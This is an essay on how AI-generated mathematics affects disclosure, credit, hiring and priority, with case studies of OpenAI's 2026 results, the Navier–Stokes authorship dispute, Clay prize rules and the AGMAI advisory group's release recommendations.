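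Most authors won't write several pages about their methods, and they don't need to. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) presents a Lean library covering 30 papers on a mathematical theory of language generation, and it describes most of what matters about how the library was made in two paragraphs and a footnote. People selected the papers and results to formalise, and AI helped write the Lean code. The footnote names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its reasoning settings.

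Li and Zhang also define levels of human audit. At the first level, a person compares the theorem statements with the paper. The second adds the algorithms, and the third adds the intermediate lemmas and how the proof depends on them. A statement that "the authors checked the results" could refer to any of these levels.

People disagree about whether authors should name the model they used. Guo would normally describe what a tool did without advertising a product, while De Bie and the LMS want the name. The name is useful because models have known weaknesses. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited badly in First Proof's June test, so a referee who knows an author used it would know to check the bibliography. De Bie also wants authors to disclose any funding or early access they got from an AI company, since these could influence what they write about its product.

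### Students and hiring

Nobody appears to have measured how AI has affected hiring in mathematics. Alper and colleagues believe the threats often fall hardest on students and early-career mathematicians, but they support this with arguments rather than data. They argue, for example, that committees may start to favour AI-assisted work for its own sake, which would hurt people who lack access to the tools or refuse to use them. OpenAI's offer of free access for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians helps only those who lack access.

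In De Bie's count, 56 percent of papers had no AI statement, so a committee comparing two applicants often cannot tell whether either found their own proofs. Dolores-Cuenca warns that fraudulent credit would distort hiring, promotion and grants, and that no step in refereeing tests whether the people who submit a paper know what is in it.

Students may also run short of suitable problems. The automated part of Acuaviva and Acuaviva's project searches arXiv papers for questions they leave open and tries to answer them. These questions are often not central to a field, so they are the kind a supervisor might give a beginner. Established mathematicians have an advantage here. Idrissi has used AI to revisit ideas saved for later in years of notes, which a new student doesn't have.

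Guo proposes that a committee ignore every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, inventing a concept or making the decisive observation. This would reward what is still scarce, but it would be very hard to apply fairly.

Whether a model can reproduce a proof depends on how many attempts it gets. In Adamczewski and Bloom's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures, each in one of three attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts would reproduce the proof 70 percent of the time and ten attempts 98 percent. The committee would also have to decide which date's models to use. A student might spend a year on a proof that no model could find when the work began, then apply for jobs after a new model had learned to produce it, perhaps from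 the student's own preprint. At the very least, the comparison should use the models that were available when the student did the work.

Others would change what counts as an achievement. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student at Bonn who opposes the use of these models, wants mathematicians to get credit for advancing human understanding. Tian and Narayanan, who study how best to use AI, reach a similar view. They expect credit to shift from discovery to posing problems, checking and explaining. Juhász notes that this would be a large change, since solving a famous old problem has until now almost guaranteed publication in a top journal.

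Committees would then need a way to test understanding. Tao's standard, a clear talk at expert level, is a natural choice, but Dolores-Cuenca points out that a speaker can do badly because of nerves, inexperience or a language barrier. A reader who replied to Dolores-Cuenca suggests discussing the work with early-career researchers in more depth instead of relying on their publication record. A committee could then ask why a lemma needs one of its assumptions, or what the applicant tried that failed. These conversations take far longer than counting papers, so most committees could hold them only with shortlisted applicants, and they would probably still draw up the shortlist partly by counting papers.

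## How should AI companies release results and credit earlier work?

Publishing first matters because committees count papers and mathematicians mainly reward the first proof of a theorem. A company with a private model can now solve a problem in days while a doctoral student is halfway through it. The student can't use the same model and may not know that the company is trying.

Most proofs combine earlier ideas, and citations show who had them. If a company leaves out citations, its model looks more original than it is, and the people who supplied the ideas lose credit.

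### Ten results in August

Both complaints came up when OpenAI released its ten results at the start of August 2026. One result concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. OpenAI's paper applied the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function in terms of powers, to the functions that give upper limits on the density, and presented this idea as new. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, points out that the idea was already in a 2016 paper, which OpenAI had not cited. Miller, of Yeshiva University, had written that paper with a collaborator, and it was the first result of an obvious Google search.

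Another result concerns groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. OpenAI's model constructed the first group known not to be sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute these ideas in the paper, and blames the company's publicity. The announcement had said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

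OpenAI changed that sentence. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make "small updates" to the paper that week. Miller had still heard nothing from the company by 16 August.

Miller told the magazine that OpenAI was overriding other people's work deliberately and systematically, and that this pointed to research misconduct. He is more cautious in his own note, where he suggests that OpenAI was careless or that its model could not find the sources of ideas it had learned in training. He would like to believe the second explanation.

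The evidence supports "systematic" better than "deliberate". Miller had stopped reading after two pages, but First Proof's referees and Xie's survey found the same weakness in other AI-written proofs. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff knew about the 2016 paper. Carelessness is still a serious fault, because OpenAI had taken responsibility for the manuscripts and a simple search would have found the paper.

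### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

A month later, a much more famous result led to a dispute about priority. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. One way to settle the question is to find a blow-up under a smooth outside force. The equation gives the force needed to produce any chosen flow that blows up, but that force normally becomes infinite or jagged too.

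Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. With his adviser, Diego Córdoba, he learned to build a blow-up from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. By 2023 they had a blow-up of this kind for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. The remaining task was to make the combined force smooth.

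Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge did this for the Euler equations in August 2026, with help from several companies' models. Lean had accepted their proof by 22 August, and they were trying to make it readable. OpenAI describes what happened next in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, its staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. On 5 September, after 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes. The work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

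OpenAI contacted the pair on 6 September. They posted their own papers just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof the next morning. Buckmaster apologised for one of the rushed papers, which he called "AI slop".

The two sides agree on who proved what in September. The last row of the table comes from November.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| The strategy, with a rough force | Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng |
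| Blow-up for Euler with a smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with several AI models |
| Blow-up for Euler with no force | OpenAI's agents |
| Blow-up for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | OpenAI's agents |
| Blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no force | Buckmaster and Alpöge |

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) names the three people in the first row and notes that OpenAI's paper cites them. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

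### What the two sides dispute

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to outside forces only after hearing about the pair's work. He has also asked whether the drafts they put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have helped the model. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it was public. It says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

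Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's proof follows a method similar to the pair's. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the strategy and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says it gave some groups of agents the version of the problem with a force and others the version without one. The agents' logs could show when each group chose its approach.

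The authorship dispute is about what was said in private conversations, and no independent body has tested either side's account. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. Bubeck says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that it seemed wrong for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. He apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career by going to the press.

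Even on Bubeck's account, the offer was a strange way to share credit. OpenAI first approached the pair believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it made sense to offer to recognise their priority. But it knew they had not solved it by the time it suggested that Buckmaster lead a rewrite. In August, the company had objected to claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI, because that would misrepresent the system's contribution. A rewrite could credit the model clearly, but it would still give the most prominent place to someone who had not found the proof.

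Bubeck's first message also described the proof as needing "very little human input", but OpenAI's announcement describes more. After the success with Euler, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. That may be true, but the staff still contributed by deciding where to send thousands of agents.

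The rumour was valuable even if OpenAI saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, because it suggested that the problem might be within reach of AI and therefore worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that rumours about Anthropic's models had prompted OpenAI's attempt. Mathematicians have always reacted to rumours, but a human rival would probably have needed months, giving the pair time to finish writing. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warned that people may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions, reversing centuries of open science.

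### What the prize rules reward

OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. Nobody could collect it soon anyway. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must meet these conditions before the institute will examine it:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published it.
- At least two years have passed since then.
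- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

If the institute decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field. Neither a proof on a company's website nor a Lean file starts the two-year wait. If a journal published OpenAI's proof in January 2028, the institute could not consider it until January 2030. The institute can relax some of its publication requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, but the rules have no similar exception to the two-year wait.

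The rules allow the institute to give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or withhold it. They don't mention AI or specify whether a company can win. They require the institute to give special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution". The institute can then name the earlier work in the citation or include its author in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could therefore receive a share without proving the final theorem.

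This is a better way to assign credit than rewarding whoever announces first. Two years is long enough for experts to trace where the main ideas came from, and the institute can credit earlier work as well as the final step. The delay would be harder to accept for ordinary theorems, since young mathematicians need credit sooner.

### The Advisory Group's recommendations

By September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement criticising how AI companies behaved towards their field. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they and the company agreed on an independent group instead. AGMAI has nine unpaid members, including Gowers, Vakil, Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. It can advise any AI company,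 but companies don't have to follow its advice.

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems. AGMAI's first task, which was urgent, was to advise the company on how to release the proofs. The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, received over 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September.

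AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody fully understands it, the company should release the proof soon and pay for the work of understanding it, without directing that work.

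The group found a "clear plurality" for its recommendations, which may be less than a majority. People who answer such a survey also tend to have strong views, so the replies don't reliably show what mathematicians as a whole want. The recommendations are still sensible, and a careful human author would follow most of them anyway.

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later. It said it had drawn on the group's advice.

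| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Said it was important to continue, while working to release the model | No |
| Release significant results soon | Released them within a week of the advice | Yes |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | Poorly |
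| Write each proof like a traditional paper | Promised better exposition in future releases | Poorly |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a record of revisions, and said it was exploring community-hosted ones | No |
| Name the model and give prompts, reasoning, time and cost for every result | Called it an "internal frontier model"; gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and average computing for the release | Partly |
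| Formalise proofs where possible and state which ones lack a formal proof | Supplied Lean code for fewer than half the manuscripts and promised more | Partly |
| Report failures and explain how it chose the problems | Gave the number attempted; its announcement doesn't explain the choice | Partly |
| Fund human understanding through existing non-profit bodies | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without naming a sum or who would distribute it | Partly |

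The group anticipated that models might not write or cite as well as mathematicians, but wanted companies to do the best they could before release. It is hard to believe that OpenAI did. In messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz complained that the citations in the Unique Games paper were "often irrelevant and confusing". She also found that the paper used earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results did not apply. Another week of prompting for better citations and clearer writing could have saved readers much more time than it took OpenAI.

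### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done"

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) condemned the release the next day. In *Statements* (2026), AHM accuses OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring that group's central request. It calls the release of more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", denies that it advances mathematics, and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

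Many people mocked one sentence of the statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson imagines G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked for proofs of all those strange identities. He thinks it is untenable to demand that nobody use AI to solve mathematicians' open problems, because it puts mathematicians' careers ahead of the public interest, violates the principle that anyone may try to solve a problem, and can't be enforced once every subscriber has access to similar models.

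Aaronson is right about the mocked sentence, since mathematicians have never needed permission to prove a theorem. AHM also goes too far in denying that the release advanced the subject, because the release settled questions that many mathematicians had worked on for years. But the statement's complaint about private models is stronger, and Aaronson's reply mostly doesn't address it. If a company will soon release a model anyway, it loses little by waiting until then to try famous problems, and the people working on those problems get a chance to use the same tool.

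OpenAI says in its defence that it needs to evaluate its models on mathematics to improve them. It could do much of this with problems whose answers are known but not yet public, as First Proof does. But such problems are scarce. First Proof uses ten at a time, whereas OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems.

AHM's boycott would also take away mathematicians' means of influencing companies. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, argues that mathematicians can't refuse to advise a company on how to do better and then complain about its behaviour. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that AI companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had cared. The October release gives some support to both views. OpenAI published its number of attempts, which it had not done in August, but ignored the advice that would have limited its choice of problems.

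### How other companies release results

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had obtained mathematical results from an unreleased research model. Anthropic has released its results in several forms. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as a note on Alpöge's own website and a Lean repository, which Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) described the same day. Anthropic posted its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a paper with a label showing how much of it people understood. Other companies would do well to use similar labels.

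On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n table of numbers. It says that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent unless the circuit's size grows faster than every fixed power of n. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum circuit size that each company proved, where c is a positive constant that may differ between the two:

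Anthropic: e^(c (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: e^(c (log n)^(5/4))

Anthropic's bound is stronger for large n and came out a few hours earlier. Such a short lead is almost no evidence of who deserves credit, since either company could have had its proof for some time. Readers need an account of when each company started, what its model had read and whose ideas it used.

Google DeepMind has been better at reporting failures. Its papers on AlphaProof Nexus and Aletheia gave the number of problems attempted, and the Aletheia study separated new solutions from ones already in the literature. Axiom's work on Fel's conjecture comes closest to following AGMAI's advice on proofs that people understand, because mathematicians wrote an article and submitted it to a journal. But this is much easier to do for a few specialised theorems than for hundreds of results at once.

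### What would help

Giving mathematicians access to the models would do the most for people already working on a problem. The European Mathematical Society calls OpenAI's use of an internal model a "major problem" for open science and equal opportunity. Access would also let outsiders repeat a company's experiments. Access alone would be enough for most of the October results, which took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But few mathematicians can spend millions of dollars on 10,000 agents, as the Navier–Stokes work required, so companies would have to offer computing time as well.

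It is difficult for a company to notify researchers who are already working on a problem before it announces a result, though doing so seems fair. OpenAI first contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge about two days before its announcement, which mainly made them publish before they were ready. A useful notice period would have to last weeks or months. The company would also need to know whom to notify, and by asking around it would learn which problems were close to a solution.

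A mathematical society could solve part of this by holding dated, encrypted drafts. Researchers could then prove what they had and when, without showing their work to a competitor or rushing out a bad paper. First Proof already encrypts its answers for a similar reason. A dated draft would protect a claim to priority but wouldn't stop someone else from finishing first, so it would have helped Buckmaster and Alpöge with Euler but not with Navier–Stokes.

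A community-run repository would be easier to set up. AGMAI calls for one with permanent identifiers, a record of every change and room for comments. arXiv offers the first two, but it limits each person to two submissions a month and requires authors who take responsibility for the whole paper, so it is poorly suited to hundreds of proofs that nobody understands. A separate site would also stop a company from quietly rewriting its claims. OpenAI's original description of its August results, for example, would have stayed online next to the corrected one.

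Someone would still have to read the papers. At First Proof's rate of about $600 of expert time per solution, one reading of all 722 manuscripts would cost about $430,000. Many are far longer than First Proof's solutions, but even ten times that sum, $4.3 million, would be comparable to what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI can afford it. Finding enough experts who want to do the work would be harder. AGMAI is right that independent bodies should choose what the experts read. If OpenAI chose, it would probably pay for readings of the results that make its models look best and leave the minor papers unread.
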